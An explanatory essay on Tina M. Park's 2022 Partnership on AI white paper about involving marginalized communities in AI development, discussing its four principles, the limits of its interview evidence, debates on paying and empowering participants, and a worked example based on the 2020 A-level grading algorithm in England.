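# Tina M. Park's "Making AI Inclusive: 4 Guiding Principles for Ethical Engagement"

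## What the white paper is and what it rests on

*Making AI Inclusive* is a white paper by the sociologist Tina M. Park on how people who build AI systems should involve people outside their own teams. The Partnership on AI (PAI), a non-profit whose partners include technology companies, universities and civil society groups, published it on 20 July 2022. The paper is about engagement, meaning any organised effort by developers to get input from outsiders, such as through interviews, workshops or longer collaborations. Park worries that such efforts can take people's knowledge and time and give them little back. She worries most about socially marginalized communities, groups that have less social, political or economic power because of factors such as race, gender, disability or migration status.

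Park thinks developers and advocates often misunderstand each other because they mean different things by "inclusion", so she asks the field to agree on some premises first. She proposes four: that participation is labour and deserves recognition, that engagement has to address the gap in power between developers and the people they consult, that outsiders can take part at every stage of development, and that inclusion belongs with other principles of responsible AI such as transparency and fairness. She then makes three recommendations, on resources, early planning and staff training.

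Park writes for AI practitioners (people who research, design, build or deploy AI systems), AI ethics researchers and others curious about responsible AI. She concedes that most practitioners who consult the public have more modest aims than remaking society. They want to make products usable by more people and to avoid the more obvious harms of biased algorithms. She also gives them a commercial reason to consult the public, since a company that understands more kinds of people can sell to more of them. She wrote the paper to restart a discussion and warns that it is not a step-by-step guide. It offers principles, questions to ask and a frank list of limitations.

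The outsiders Park has in mind include users, whom companies already study, and "impacted non-users", people who are affected by a system but are neither its users nor its customers. Her example is the algorithm that determined students' grades in the United Kingdom in 2020 for their A-levels, the school-leaving exams on which university places largely depend. Ofqual, the exam regulator in England, was the algorithm's user, and the students were impacted non-users. A team doing ordinary user research could have interviewed every official who worked with the system without speaking to any students.

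### The organisation and the author

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016, according to its timeline. Its partners now range from OpenAI and Microsoft to the American Civil Liberties Union and UNICEF, as its *Annual Report 2025* shows. The white paper's advice that technology companies spend more and share decisions therefore comes from a body that such companies helped to create and still help to fund. The organisation's *Transparency and Governance* page describes some protections against undue influence. Companies give their main contributions as general support, not tied to any programme. The bylaws require as many board members from non-profits as from companies, and the board does not decide what individual projects conclude.

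The white paper fits PAI's account of itself reasonably well. Park writes that for-profit companies often lack material support for inclusive work, which is unflattering to the funders, but she doesn't name any company that fell short.

Park studied urban planning at New York University, then earned a doctorate in sociology at Brown University. Her Partnership on AI (PAI) biography mentions research on housing prices in the Great Recession, consulting on property development, and work on how sociologists design studies of race and racism. She joined PAI as a research fellow and had become its Head of Inclusive Research and Design by March 2023. Since May 2026 she has been executive director of Upturn, a research and advocacy organisation that works on technology and civil rights (Upturn, 2026).

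Park is the white paper's only named author. She thanks several colleagues but doesn't say that PAI's partners endorsed the four principles, so reading them as an industry agreement would be a mistake.

### Participation and inclusion

The paper grew out of Methods for Inclusion, a research project that PAI launched in November 2020. The aim was to adapt lessons for AI developers from fields that had debated public involvement for decades, including urban planning, education, public health and community organising. Park and Yang (2020) announced the project in a post, *Methods for Inclusion*, and based it on a distinction between participation and inclusion.

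In the white paper, participation just means getting other people involved. The word leaves open who they are, how long they stay and what their involvement is for, so organisations tend to measure it by counting participants. Inclusion is participation that aims to bring people into a group and give them a part in its decisions. It also recognises that some people can take part only if someone makes special arrangements for them. If a company surveys ten thousand users about a new feature when no answer could change the launch, it has achieved a great deal of participation but no inclusion by this standard.

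Park developed the point in an essay for *AI Principles to Practice* (2021), by Ema, Gal and colleagues. She argued that organisations can use participation to extract work without pay or credit, or to make existing arrangements look legitimate by collecting views and then leaving them out of the result. She also discussed Twitter's machine-learning system for cropping images, which favoured white faces over Black ones. The company had tested the system for bias and was trying to diversify its workforce, yet it missed the problem until a user found it two years after the system went live.

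The Twitter case is good evidence that outsiders can see what a well-intentioned team overlooks. It is weaker evidence for planned engagement, because users found the fault on their own in a finished product and complained. A panel of the same users could plausibly have caught it before release, but that is a guess.

PAI had meanwhile tried a planned engagement of its own. In 2019 it was drafting ABOUT ML, guidance on how developers should document machine-learning systems, and it asked the Tech Policy Lab at the University of Washington to run its Diverse Voices method on the draft. The lab had designed the method to improve technology policy documents before publication, using panels from under-represented groups. For an earlier paper on augmented reality, its panels had included people with disabilities and people with experience of prison. For ABOUT ML, it held three panels in Seattle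 with "experiential experts", people who know a subject from life or work rather than from technical training.

One panel consisted of people who buy IT systems for their organisations. According to the recruitment email in Partnership on AI's *Appendix B*, each member would spend one or two hours reading the draft, two hours in a meeting, and another hour or two checking a revised version. The fee was $200, or between $33 and $50 an hour.

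The panels had some effect. Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML Reference Document* credits them with recommending its coloured boxes, which explain concepts to lay readers. PAI also meant the panels' comments to be the last edits before any release they reviewed. But according to PAI's *About This Document and Version Numbering*, a steering committee recruited from partner organisations guided the drafting. Each release needed approval by "rough consensus", and the page describes no vote for the panellists.

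Park and Yang learned from this that Diverse Voices takes a lot of time and money and doesn't suit every stage of a project. The more fundamental lesson was that the method could not guarantee that a final product would reflect what participants had said, even though they were paid and treated with respect, because whoever ran the project still made the decisions. Paying people and giving them influence are separate problems, which is probably why the white paper gives each its own principle.

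The distinction between participation and inclusion is much less clear in the white paper than in the work that led up to it. Park complains in the paper that "inclusion" is ambiguous, but then defines "participation" instead. She defines it broadly, as any direct or indirect contribution to creating, developing, deploying or sustaining an AI system, which includes people whose data trained a model without their knowledge. She gives no equivalent definition of inclusion. She describes inclusive AI as systems made with the active engagement of people outside the development team, which would count only as participation by the 2020 standard. The paper is easier to follow with the older definition in mind.

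### The traditions behind the principles

Park credits five bodies of thought for her principles, in one sentence with a reference or two for each. What follows is a rough guide to what each contributes:

- **Indigenous AI** asks what AI would look like if Indigenous peoples designed it from their own knowledge and protocols. Park cites a 2020 position paper by Lewis and colleagues.
- **Feminist human-computer interaction** studies whom the design of technology serves and whom it neglects, with gender as its starting point. Her reference is Sasha Costanza-Chock's *Design Justice*, a book that wants affected communities to lead design.
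- **Crip technoscience** treats disabled people as experts and designers of everyday life, and uses technology for political ends. "Crip" reclaims an insult.
- **Data justice**, as Linnet Taylor set it out in 2017, concerns fairness in the way data make people visible, represent them and affect their treatment.
- **Critical race theory** looks for racism in institutions and rules as well as in individual prejudice. Park cites Ruha Benjamin's *Race After Technology*, on tools that reproduce discrimination while appearing neutral, and work by Hanna and colleagues on how fairness research handles race.

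The third is perhaps the easiest to picture. In her essay for Ema and colleagues, Park describes the curb cut, the small ramp where a pavement meets the road. American cities have curb cuts largely because wheelchair users and other disabled people, who knew something about streets that the engineers did not, campaigned for them. Parents with pushchairs and travellers with suitcases turned out to want them too.

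Park does not say which of the five traditions supports which principle, or where the traditions might disagree. She says that the scholars she cites have written far more on these questions than she does here. A reader who doubts, for example, that giving data to a company is a kind of work will have to look elsewhere for the full argument.

### The interviews and their limits

The paper's evidence comes mainly from a study that Park calls "Towards An Inclusive AI". It included nearly 70 interviews with AI practitioners and researchers, data scientists, user-experience researchers and other technologists. Over a third of them worked outside the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and Canada. Park also reviewed research on public engagement from several disciplines, held discussions with industry experts, and did supplementary interviews with an unspecified number of advocates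 for social equity and diversity.

Seventy interviews is a lot for a study of this kind, and their geographical spread is a strength. They are good evidence of what gets in practitioners' way. Some interviewees had to create opportunities to hear from anyone outside the project team, and some resented the time they spent persuading managers that outside input was worth having. Even colleagues at the same organisation differed widely in their knowledge of how their systems were built and would be used.

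The paper doesn't establish how common any of this is. PAI recruited interviewees through an open call for people who said they already used participatory practices. Most told Park that their interest came from a personal commitment to social equity, as one would expect from people who answer such a call, so their answers reveal little about AI developers in general. The recruitment method casts less doubt on the complaints about managers. If people who care enough to volunteer for an interview struggle to get time and money for engagement, their less committed colleagues are unlikely to be doing more of it.

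Park gives no counts for most findings and is seldom more precise than "the majority." She also quotes no interviewee. *Going public* (2023), a study of public participation in commercial AI labs, had only 12 interviews, but it includes a table of participants, the dates, the recruitment method and the questions, so readers can judge how far to trust those interviews in a way they can't with Park's 70. Partnership on AI's *Methods for Inclusion* FAQ, a page for prospective interviewees, adds a few details. Partnership on AI planned hour-long, loosely structured conversations between autumn 2020 and spring 2021, and offered $75 for each.

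A more awkward gap is that the white paper reports no interviews with members, as such, of the communities its principles are meant to protect. The FAQ invited advocates who worked with, among others, Black and Indigenous communities, targets of police surveillance, undocumented workers and people with little access to technology, so that they could explain why such people would or wouldn't want to work with AI developers. These advocates may know their communities very well, and some may belong to them, but what the white paper says about the communities' wishes is still mostly second-hand. Its claim that marginalized groups distrust engagement relies on published research, and two of the three works Park cites there concern minorities' views of research studies, one of them in light of the Tuskegee syphilis study. The distrust may well extend to AI companies, but Park's interviews were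 not set up to measure it.

The white paper does not test whether its principles work. PAI had planned a third phase of the project, in which it would try inclusive methods on its own work and write up the results as case studies, but the paper contains none. It also does not compare projects that followed the principles with projects that did not. The principles are best read as ethical arguments, informed by what practitioners told Park about their jobs.

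The full study might have answered some of these questions. The July 2022 PDF of the white paper lists the study, "Towards An Inclusive AI", as forthcoming. The web version by Park no longer describes it that way, but web searches for the title and for Park's publications turn up no separate report. Partnership on AI's *Inclusive Research & Design* page, which gives a history of the programme, lists the white paper among its 2022 publications but does not mention the study. The findings could have appeared under another title. As far as the public record shows, though, PAI never published the study in full, so outsiders have only the short summary in the white paper.

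## The four principles and the case for sharing power

Park presents the four principles as operating assumptions that a team should accept before it chooses a method. Some require more of a team than others, and only two contain the word "must".

### Participation is labour

AI systems need large amounts of data, and Park points out that the public already supplies much of it. She concludes that these people are doing part of the work and deserve recognition. For example, much early progress in image recognition relied on ImageNet, a collection of roughly 14 million labelled photographs. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, count more than 49,000 workers in 167 countries who sorted and checked the images through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and this count doesn't include the people who took the photographs.

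Park argues that if participation is work, it requires active consent. A team has to ask people before it uses their contributions, let them opt out, and offer compensation to those who agree. People should also be able to withdraw from a project or system they find harmful or just unappealing. She takes this idea of consent from Sloane, Moss and colleagues, who give more concrete examples in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020). They suggest a banner in Google Maps to explain when users' behaviour helps train a model, an alternative for people who don't want to classify photographs for free in a reCAPTCHA security check, and proper support for content moderators.

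Park says recognition could vary with how passive the contribution is, what it is for and how much expertise it takes, but she provides no scale. On a natural reading, a deaf teacher who spends six months correcting a sign-language system should get a professional fee and a credit, while someone whose holiday photograph ends up in a training set might get a notice and a way to remove it. A team would have to work out the cases in between and decide what withdrawal means once a model has trained on the data, because deleting a photograph from the dataset doesn't remove its influence on that model.

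### Engagement must address power

The project itself creates part of the gap between developers and the people they consult. Outsiders rarely see proprietary information or make major decisions. They can get access only through the developers, who may lack the authority to grant it, and they have little recourse if refused. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Inclusive AI* (2025), a practical resource on public engagement with Park as lead author, states that the company sponsoring an engagement can end it at any time and keeps control of the data. Participants can choose whether to take part, but may have little or no control over what the company does with their answers.

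The rest of the gap predates any project. Park mentions colonisation, discrimination and exclusion, and the long experience of Black Americans whose bodies and labour made money for other people. People with such a history have reason to doubt that a company will take their opinions seriously. Even a considerate researcher inherits the mistrust that worse researchers created, and can't undo it in one friendly two-hour session. Racism and misogyny may also continue to affect the relationship. Because these inequalities overlap, the white women may still do most of the talking on a panel balanced by gender alone.

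Park asks teams to adopt policies that reduce these differences, so that they build "with" people instead of "for" them, but she doesn't name any policies under this principle. Birhane and colleagues are more specific. They want teams to say how they will handle differences in power among participants, how the process allows for disagreement, and whether people can refuse or withdraw without harm to themselves or their communities. They also ask how participants can question whether the product should exist.

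### Participation can enter at every stage

Companies often consult people late, when the product is nearly finished. They tend to give the job to user-experience researchers, who are good at identifying whom a system might affect but may not know the model in detail or have permission to improve it. If Ofqual had invited students to try its grading system a week before results day in 2020, the students could have said that the results page was confusing, but it would have been too late to ask whether an algorithm should determine their grades at all.

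Park claims that outsiders can shape every stage, including the choice of purpose. Masakhane, an online community that works on African languages, is good evidence that they can. Birhane and colleagues describe how more than 400 people from over 20 countries organised themselves, moved freely between roles and voted on meeting agendas. Their translation project sought participants' input at every level, from speaking the languages to building the models, and produced benchmarks for translating English into 39 African languages. But Masakhane had no shareholders or launch date, so it is weaker evidence that a commercial team could work the same way.

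A team would have to change more than its timing. Birhane and colleagues also ask whether participants' insights could lead a team to collect its data again or revise its plans for evaluating harm. A late workshop may do more good than an early one if only the late one can reopen such decisions.

### Inclusion belongs with other principles

Frameworks for responsible AI often discuss transparency, accountability, privacy, reliability and fairness one at a time. Park thinks they depend on one another and on inclusion. Her example is documentation. A company can publish a full account of its model and call itself transparent, but if only engineers can understand the document, the people the model affects learn nothing from it. Even a clear document is of limited use to them if they can't hold the developers accountable for harm. A team that took this seriously would ask lay readers to try its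 documentation before release, as PAI did with ABOUT ML, and would give them a way to complain.

This principle is the shortest and least developed. Park doesn't discuss what a team should do when inclusion conflicts with another principle, such as privacy. For example, a team has to ask about disability or migration status to check that it has reached disabled people or migrants, but some participants have good reason to keep that information private.

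### The case for sharing power

Park never sets out a single argument for sharing power, but her principles and conclusion contain one. It goes roughly like this:

1. AI systems owe much of their value to contributions from the public.
2. The people who contribute control neither the information about a system nor the decisions about it.
3. Companies and other institutions have exploited some of these people before, so their mistrust is reasonable.
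4. If developers take more of their time and knowledge and give them no influence, most of the gains go to the developers. The engagement may then deepen the inequality that the developers hoped to reduce.

The conclusion claims only a risk, and a stronger claim would be hard to defend. Someone who earns $75 for an hour's conversation, and later sees the company fix the fault she described, isn't worse off. The gap between her and the company may still grow, because the company now has a better product and her knowledge, and can say it consulted people. Birhane and colleagues quote Sherry Arnstein, who in 1969 ranked forms of citizen participation by how much power citizens got. Arnstein wrote that participation without a redistribution of power lets the powerful claim they considered every side when only some sides can benefit.

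An early step in the argument is weaker, because contributing to something doesn't ordinarily give a person control over it. A bricklayer who has been paid fairly gets no vote on what happens in the building. The A-level students had a strong claim to a say because the algorithm decided their grades, and that claim would have been just as strong if they had supplied no data. Park relies on both contribution and being affected without separating them, but being affected by a system seems a better reason for having influence over it.

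Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) do separate them in *Position*, which argues for a "Right to AI". One of their arguments is the democratic one that people should have input into decisions that affect them. Another is that society produces data collectively and should therefore govern it collectively.

Park describes a range of ways for developers to share power. At the high end are long relationships in which communities direct "the purpose and intention" of a project. She clearly admires these but concedes that most practitioners, especially in commercial work, are less likely to attempt them. At the low end, she asks such practitioners to notice when they are not gathering input and to address the problems that may result. In between, she suggests that where no community members take part in decisions, the staff who deal with the public should have authority to act in the community's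 interests. She never says that a company must hand over control. Even where she says that engagement "must" address power asymmetries, she asks only for measures that mitigate them.

Mushkani and colleagues want the public to have more power than Park asks for. Their ranking starts with people simply consuming AI services, moves up through company-controlled feedback and government regulation, and ends with citizen control, which might include cooperative ownership of training data and citizen assemblies to oversee deployment. Much of what Park asks of commercial teams would only reach the level of company-controlled feedback.

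Mushkani and colleagues answer the objection that citizens lack expertise by saying that in fields such as aviation, communities could set the aims and leave technical parameters to specialists. They also cite WeBuildAI, in which donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organisations designed an algorithm to allocate food donations. In a test on historical data, the algorithm gave higher priority to organisations serving poor areas with little access to food than human allocators had. That is encouraging, but everyone in the project broadly wanted to feed people, and a company has less in common with the workers its product might replace.

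### Does scraped data count as participation?

Park's broad definition of participation includes unpaid data work, and Sloane and colleagues use the word just as widely. They distinguish participation as work, such as labelling images or unwittingly supplying traffic data to Google Maps, from participation as consultation, through short-term projects such as workshops, and participation as justice, through long partnerships for mutual benefit. But they call unpaid data work "participation" in order to criticise it, since in their view it doesn't really involve anyone in design.

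Birhane and colleagues reject the wide use of "participation". They argue that a person can't participate without knowing it, and they warn against confusing participation with labour. Their objection is reasonable, because if everyone whose data a company scraped were a participant, every large language model would already count as a product of mass public participation. Partnership on AI's later *Guidance for Inclusive AI* uses narrower language for data collection, describing data providers as people "knowingly volunteering" their data.

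Park could reply that companies have profited from what these people made, and that calling them participants reminds everyone that they have a claim to consent and payment. The claim is reasonable, but it doesn't depend on the word "participant", because anyone whose work a company took without asking has grounds for complaint. It would be clearer to say that scraping uses people's work without their participation, and that this is part of what is wrong with it.

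Paying the people who wrote a model's training data is harder. If a company split $1 billion evenly among a billion of them, each would get a dollar. PAI suggests "data dividends" for people who contribute to a dataset. These make more sense for a few hundred people who record their voices for a speech system than for everyone who has posted online.

### Does payment confer any power?

Payment alone gives people little influence, as Park and Yang had already learned from the Diverse Voices panels. A fee may even reduce their influence, since people who need the money may hesitate to criticise whoever is paying.

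Mushkani (2026), in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, proposes providing both through a "participation ledger", a machine-readable log designed mainly for AI in public services. The ledger links each contribution to the change developers made in response, and each change to a test they can repeat on later versions. In Mushkani's example, residents at a workshop on a waterfront promenade notice that an image generator leaves out continuous wheelchair-accessible paths. A facilitator logs the complaint and the terms of consent and payment. The developers change the system and add a test for accessible paths, which the current version passes and a later update fails. A community representative then issues a "capability voucher", which pauses the image generator until the developers fix the fault. The people who contributed the test earn "participation credits", which the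 organisation can turn into payment.

An organisation could easily adopt the credits, which are a form of pay, without the vouchers, which are a form of power. Vouchers work only if whoever runs the system has agreed to honour them, in its release process or in a contract.

Mushkani reports no long-term deployment of the ledger, so nobody yet knows whether it would change much. There is better evidence that projects need something like it. Mushkani checked the public documents of four urban-planning projects, including several of Mushkani's own. Only one specified its compensation terms, and none fully documented how contributions had led to changes.

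Mushkani concedes that a ledger can't resolve inequalities of power and could encourage organisations to fill in fields for show. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) similarly argues that participatory AI governance is highly effective at documenting what communities say but doesn't let it constrain institutions. A ledger with credits and no vouchers would probably have the same problem.

Even people who control their own project can lose control of its results. Birhane and colleagues call this co-optation, and trace it to British colonial administrators in Africa, who ruled through local chiefs and so claimed legitimacy "under the veneer of participation". Masakhane is vulnerable to a modern version because its members share their data, and a company with more computing power could use it to build profitable products and give little back.

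In 2018, Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of speech in ten days as part of the Te Hiku language project. The community then kept the recordings away from companies, and it insists that any technology built on them must directly and primarily benefit Māori people. The community had power because it held recordings that companies wanted, so it didn't need a company to grant it a say.

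### Should a team that cannot share decisions engage at all?

Most people whom a company consults have no such asset, and most teams that consult them can't give away major decisions. Sloane and colleagues doubt that a company can practise participation as justice, and say that "design justice" is almost an oxymoron in a corporate context. Under participation as justice, as *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) explains it, communities help to determine "if and how" developers build a model. Few product teams could let communities help decide whether to build one.

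Sloane and colleagues accept that short-term consultation may be the most a team can do. In that case, they want the team to design it for the particular context, give marginalized people room to shape the system, and avoid calling the result justice. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Inclusive AI* gives similar advice. It says communities would ideally have the authority to reject harmful technologies, but a company may not be able to give up that much power. A team should therefore work out in advance what participants can realistically change, and tell them.

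This seems right. A team that can't change its business model can still learn from blind users that a screen reader skips half the buttons, fix the problem and pay them for their help. If the team refused on principle to consult them, those users would have less influence and a worse product. The case for not consulting people is much stronger when nothing they say could change anything. The engagement then takes up their time and gives the company an undeserved reputation for listening.

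Some decisions shouldn't depend on a company's consultations. Birhane and colleagues argue that private engagement can't replace democratic politics, particularly where a system involves the coercive enforcement of law. *Participatory AI* (2025) adds that when power is very unequal, communities sometimes need tools to resist AI systems, because being invited to help design them may not be enough.

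### Park's three tests

Park returned to the subject after the Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025, which produced a signed statement in favour of inclusive AI but little clarity about how to achieve it. In *Meeting the Paris Summit Goal for ‘More Inclusive’ AI*, Park (2025) argues that asking whether a company talked to anyone outside isn't enough, because whether an engagement harms or empowers people depends on how the organisers treat them, whether it maintains or disrupts the power relations between the two sides, and what it produces. By these tests, PAI's own ABOUT ML panels treated people well and produced modest improvements, but left power relations largely unchanged.

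Judging an engagement by what it produces is a useful addition to the 2022 principles, because a team could ask for consent, pay people properly and consult them from the first week, and still ignore everything they told it. Park also gives more attention to disagreement among participants, whose demands may conflict. Giving power to "the community" doesn't solve the problem of deciding between those demands.

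Park also writes that engagement is not good in itself and cannot rectify inherently harmful products, among which she includes AI systems for enhancing warfare. Partnership on AI concludes that developers should not involve people in designing products that will harm them, since their insights could make the harm worse. A clear case would be asking refugees to improve a camera system that a government uses to target refugees. Other cases are less clear, and Park offers no way to tell which products are inherently harmful. Many people would dispute her military example, including some who rely on such systems for their defence. Participants could help to judge a product, but only if the organisers let them conclude that nobody should build it.

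## How to plan an engagement by the paper's recommendations

Park turns her principles into three recommendations: commit time and resources, write a strategy for inclusion before development begins, and train the staff. For each, she suggests a few actions and notes its limits. A team can follow them in that order but should probably start some of the training early, because the people who write the strategy need it too.

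### Commit time, staff and money

Park found that practitioners' personal commitment to social equity made a difference only when their organisations backed it with material support. She asks organisations to create explicit roles for people who look after relationships with communities, and to draw on fields such as anthropology, community organising and disability studies. She also asks them to leave time in each sprint, the short cycle in which software teams plan their work, to collect people's views and decide what to do about them. Teams can easily underestimate how much time this takes. For example, a team that holds a workshop on the second Thursday of a two-week sprint has one day to make sense of it before planning the next sprint.

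Money and staff may change little if the team can't act on what it hears. A company could hire an anthropologist, pay sixty participants and still ship the product it had planned. Where community members have no seat in decisions, Park's fallback is to authorise the staff who liaise with the public to act in the community's interests. Without that authority, she expects people to see the engagement as "participant washing", which means exaggerating slight public involvement to make an organisation look inclusive.

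Strictly, participant washing requires exaggeration. A company that interviews eight disabled people is guilty of it if it calls the interviews "co-design with the disabled community", but not if it just says it interviewed eight disabled people, however little it learned. One simple safeguard is to publish the number of participants, the questions and the resulting changes whenever the company mentions the engagement in public.

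Park doesn't say how much authority a liaison needs. A liaison who can only write memos has very little, but it would be useful if she could delay a release until the product manager answers a complaint. Even then, the company pays her salary and the community can't dismiss her, so having a liaison is clearly second best to giving community members a part in the decision.

### Write the strategy before development starts

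Because projects vary so much, Park thinks a strategy for each one, drafted alongside its work plan, may be more effective than a general company policy. The strategy should cover six tasks: identify marginalized stakeholders, understand power, identify resources, choose integration points, recognise contributions and build accountability. She admits that drafting it may take several rounds, which may be too much for small teams, and that in 2022 they had no ready-made guidelines to use. Colleagues may also ignore the finished strategy unless they have an incentive to follow it.

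Park's example of the algorithm that graded England's A-levels in 2020 is useful for explaining these tasks because Ofqual, the exams regulator, published so much about it. The algorithm was a statistical model rather than machine learning, and Ofqual designed it for exam boards to run, but the planning questions are the same.

On 18 March 2020 the education secretary cancelled the summer's exams because of Covid-19. On 31 March he directed Ofqual to keep the distribution of grades similar to previous years as far as possible. As Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains, teachers supplied a predicted grade for each student in each subject and ranked the students within each grade. For most classes, the algorithm then worked roughly like this:

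1. It took the grades that the school's students had achieved in the subject from 2017 to 2019.
2. It adjusted that distribution if this year's students had done better or worse in earlier exams than their predecessors.
3. It lined up this year's students in their teachers' order and gave out the grades from the top.

A student's grade therefore depended heavily on the results of earlier students at the same school. If nobody there had earned an A* in physics for three years, the best physicist in the class was unlikely to get one unless her year had much stronger earlier results than previous years. Where a school had very few students in a subject, the algorithm gave more weight to the teachers' predicted grades or used them unchanged.

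Ofqual had a serious reason for overriding teachers, whose predictions would have raised the share of A-level grades at A or above from 25.2% in 2019 to 37.7%. Some schools were probably also more generous than others. But the algorithm lowered 39.1% of the teachers' grades, about 280,000, and raised only about 2%. The share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points at independent schools and by 0.3 points at sixth-form and further-education colleges. Small classes probably explain part of that gap, because the algorithm gave more weight to their teachers' generous predictions.

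Ofqual reported no evidence that the process had introduced bias. According to its *Annex Q* (2020), the algorithm adjusted grades by similar amounts across socio-economic groups, though adjustments were larger for better-off students at A and A* and larger for less well-off students at lower grades. Even so, the decision to award teachers' grades instead came on 17 August, according to a notice on Ofqual's *Letter to Heads of Centre* (2020). Students kept the algorithm's grade where it was higher, according to the *Annual Report and Accounts 2020 to 2021*, in which Ofqual concedes that the algorithmic approach "did not command public confidence".

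### The six tasks, worked through

**Identify marginalized stakeholders.** The team needs to find people whom the system may affect but whom nobody usually consults. The 274,567 A-level students were all impacted non-users, but some had more to lose than others. A team would probably think of disabled students, ethnic minorities and students from poor families. The way the algorithm works suggests adding strong students at schools with weak past results. A check on average grades by ethnicity or income could miss these students, since they may belong to any ethnic or income group. Someone who understands the model should therefore help with this task, which a team might otherwise leave to its outreach staff.

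**Understand power.** The minister set the main constraint, Ofqual designed the model and teachers ranked the students, who controlled almost nothing. Ofqual told schools not to disclose their judgements to students or parents, so that teachers could decide without undue pressure. That was reasonable, but it also meant that students couldn't point out a mistake before it affected their grade. If Ofqual had recruited a student through her school in April, she might have had to criticise the system in front of teachers who were about to rank her. Recruiting through youth organisations and keeping the names from schools would have been safer.

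**Identify resources.** Suppose Ofqual had convened a panel of 24 students for three two-hour online sessions and paid them £25 an hour. The fees would have come to £3,600, or £150 each. These figures are invented. The full cost would have been several times higher, because with schools closed, some students would have needed a laptop or mobile data, others might have needed a sign-language interpreter, and all of them would have needed a statistician to explain the model in plain words. Partnership on AI tells business leaders to think of "hundreds of thousands rather than millions" for public engagement. A modest panel would cost much less than that, and very little compared with regrading a country's exams.

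**Choosing integration points.** When Ofqual consulted the public, the minister had already asked for a grade distribution like that of previous years. The consultation could influence how Ofqual met that constraint, but had little chance of removing it. Ofqual sought views from students, parents and equality groups, and its initial policy consultation drew more than 12,500 responses. According to Ofqual, 89% of respondents supported its aims for adjusting the grades, and 54% agreed that statistics should generally count for more than teachers' predictions. After reading the comments, Ofqual clarified that making the method transparent and easy to explain mattered less than its other aims.

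A panel could hardly have met in the 13 days between the cancellation and the minister's direction. April and May were more realistic, because Ofqual was then testing 11 versions of the model on 2019 data. It mainly compared how often each version predicted a student's exact grade. Excluding schools with few entries, it also reported that more than 90% of predictions were within one grade in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. A student who needed three As for university might have replied that she could lose her place over one grade. A teacher might have noticed that the tests ranked students by their actual 2019 exam marks, and that there would be no exam marks in 2020.

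Park also asks whether participants can change the integration points. In this case, the panel might have asked to meet again in July to see trial results before the exam boards issued the real ones.

**Recognise contributions.** Paying the panel would have been easy, but it would have been harder to pay what Park calls passive participants, such as people whose data train a model. The exam board Pearson's diagram of the algorithm, *The Direct Centre-level Performance approach* (2020), includes the results and earlier attainment of candidates from 2017 to 2019 among the inputs. Figures in Ofqual's *A levels in 2019* (2019) imply that about 740,000 18-year-olds in England took at least one A-level in those three years. Paying each of them the panel's £150 would have cost about £111 million. Even paying them £1 each would have cost over 200 times as much as the panel's fees, not counting the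 expense of finding people who had left school.

It isn't obvious that Ofqual owed former students money. They had taken the exams for their own benefit, and each person's results made little difference to the model. Park's question about whether participants can withdraw their data is even more awkward, because withdrawals would have changed other people's grades. If former students with poor results had withdrawn them, their school's record would have improved and this year's students would have received higher grades. Clear public notice of how the model would use past results is cheaper and more workable. Ofqual did announce in May how many years of results it would use.

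**Building accountability.** Students who thought their grade was wrong could take an exam in the autumn, but this put most of the work on them and was little help if they wanted to start university that autumn. More forceful accountability came from outside. Ofqual's chair apologised publicly. After regulators abandoned their algorithms, the Royal Statistical Society asked the statistics watchdog to investigate, according to the society's *RSS welcomes the publication of OSR's review*. The resulting review, the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, looked for lessons across all four UK nations. But all this came after students had received their results, and no student could have started it alone.

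A better plan would have included a check before release. For example, Ofqual and the panel could have agreed that a person would review every grade the algorithm lowered by two or more. There were about 25,000 of these, which is a lot for one office, but a typical school would have had only a handful.

### Train the whole team

The third recommendation is to hold regular workshops on responsible AI for all staff. Park wants the workshops to cover how inclusion works alongside principles such as transparency, and what different participatory methods are for. An engineer who thinks a survey and a citizens' panel serve the same purpose will naturally choose the survey because it is cheaper. Park says developers need enough shared language to work with experts in social inequality, but don't have to become experts themselves.

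Training could also be concrete. Ofqual's staff might have spent an afternoon following one imaginary student from her teacher's ranking, through the algorithm, to her final grade and lost university offer.

Park concedes that voluntary training can't make unwilling people learn. She hopes that visible support from senior leaders will improve adoption. A company could also make the workshops compulsory, which would at least ensure people attend. Neither helps practitioners who work alone or at a start-up with no training programme, so she wants the field to offer them free courses as well as paid ones.

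### What the 2025 guidance adds

Park's six tasks are mostly questions, and a team that has never run an engagement may not know how to answer them. Partnership on AI (PAI) has since drafted guidance that partly addresses this problem. In 2023 it convened a Global Task Force for Inclusive AI to turn existing research into practices that companies could use. In 2024 it released the draft, and its announcement, *Stakeholder Engagement for Responsible AI*, invited comments from developers, marginalized communities, civil society and government agencies. Participants at a workshop, *Practicing Inclusivity in AI*, tried out the draft and discussed how people might apply such guidance harmfully.

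The final *Guidance for Inclusive AI*, published in 2025, includes an interactive tool. A team chooses one of three types of model and one of five purposes, such as testing for risks or overseeing a released product, and the tool lists common problems and recommended practices. Partnership on AI describes it as a brainstorming tool rather than a definitive checklist, so it doesn't quite provide the step-by-step guide that the white paper lacked.

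Partnership on AI suggests that a team work out what participants can change by asking whether they can veto a product, alter the engagement while it is under way, own the data it collects, or take part without signing a non-disclosure agreement. A company may answer no to all four questions, but it should know its answers before it writes the invitation. An honest invitation from Ofqual might have said that students could influence how small classes were treated and how appeals worked, but not the national share of A grades.

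Partnership on AI also warns about coercive pressure. People may feel obliged to praise a product when the company is paying them, and a charity may avoid criticising a company whose grant it hopes to win. Inviting someone to be candid probably isn't enough if they fear losing a job or a grant. Partnership on AI advises teams to consult experts who know how such pressure works in the group concerned, and to assess the risks of the engagement itself before it begins.

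Intermediaries can help with this. These are people or organisations, such as academics and advocacy groups, who know both the technology and the community. They can find participants whom a company wouldn't reach and help it understand what they say. But they can also influence who gets invited, and a company may struggle to judge how good a consultant's relationships with a community are. Partnership on AI lists itself as an example of an intermediary, so it has some stake in this advice.

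Companies that keep returning to the same few groups cause "participation fatigue", a drain on people's time and energy, especially when they have to keep retelling painful experiences. Partnership on AI tells teams to read the existing research and deal with known harms before asking anyone about them. For example, a team building a hiring tool shouldn't need another panel of blind applicants to learn that its forms must work with a screen reader.

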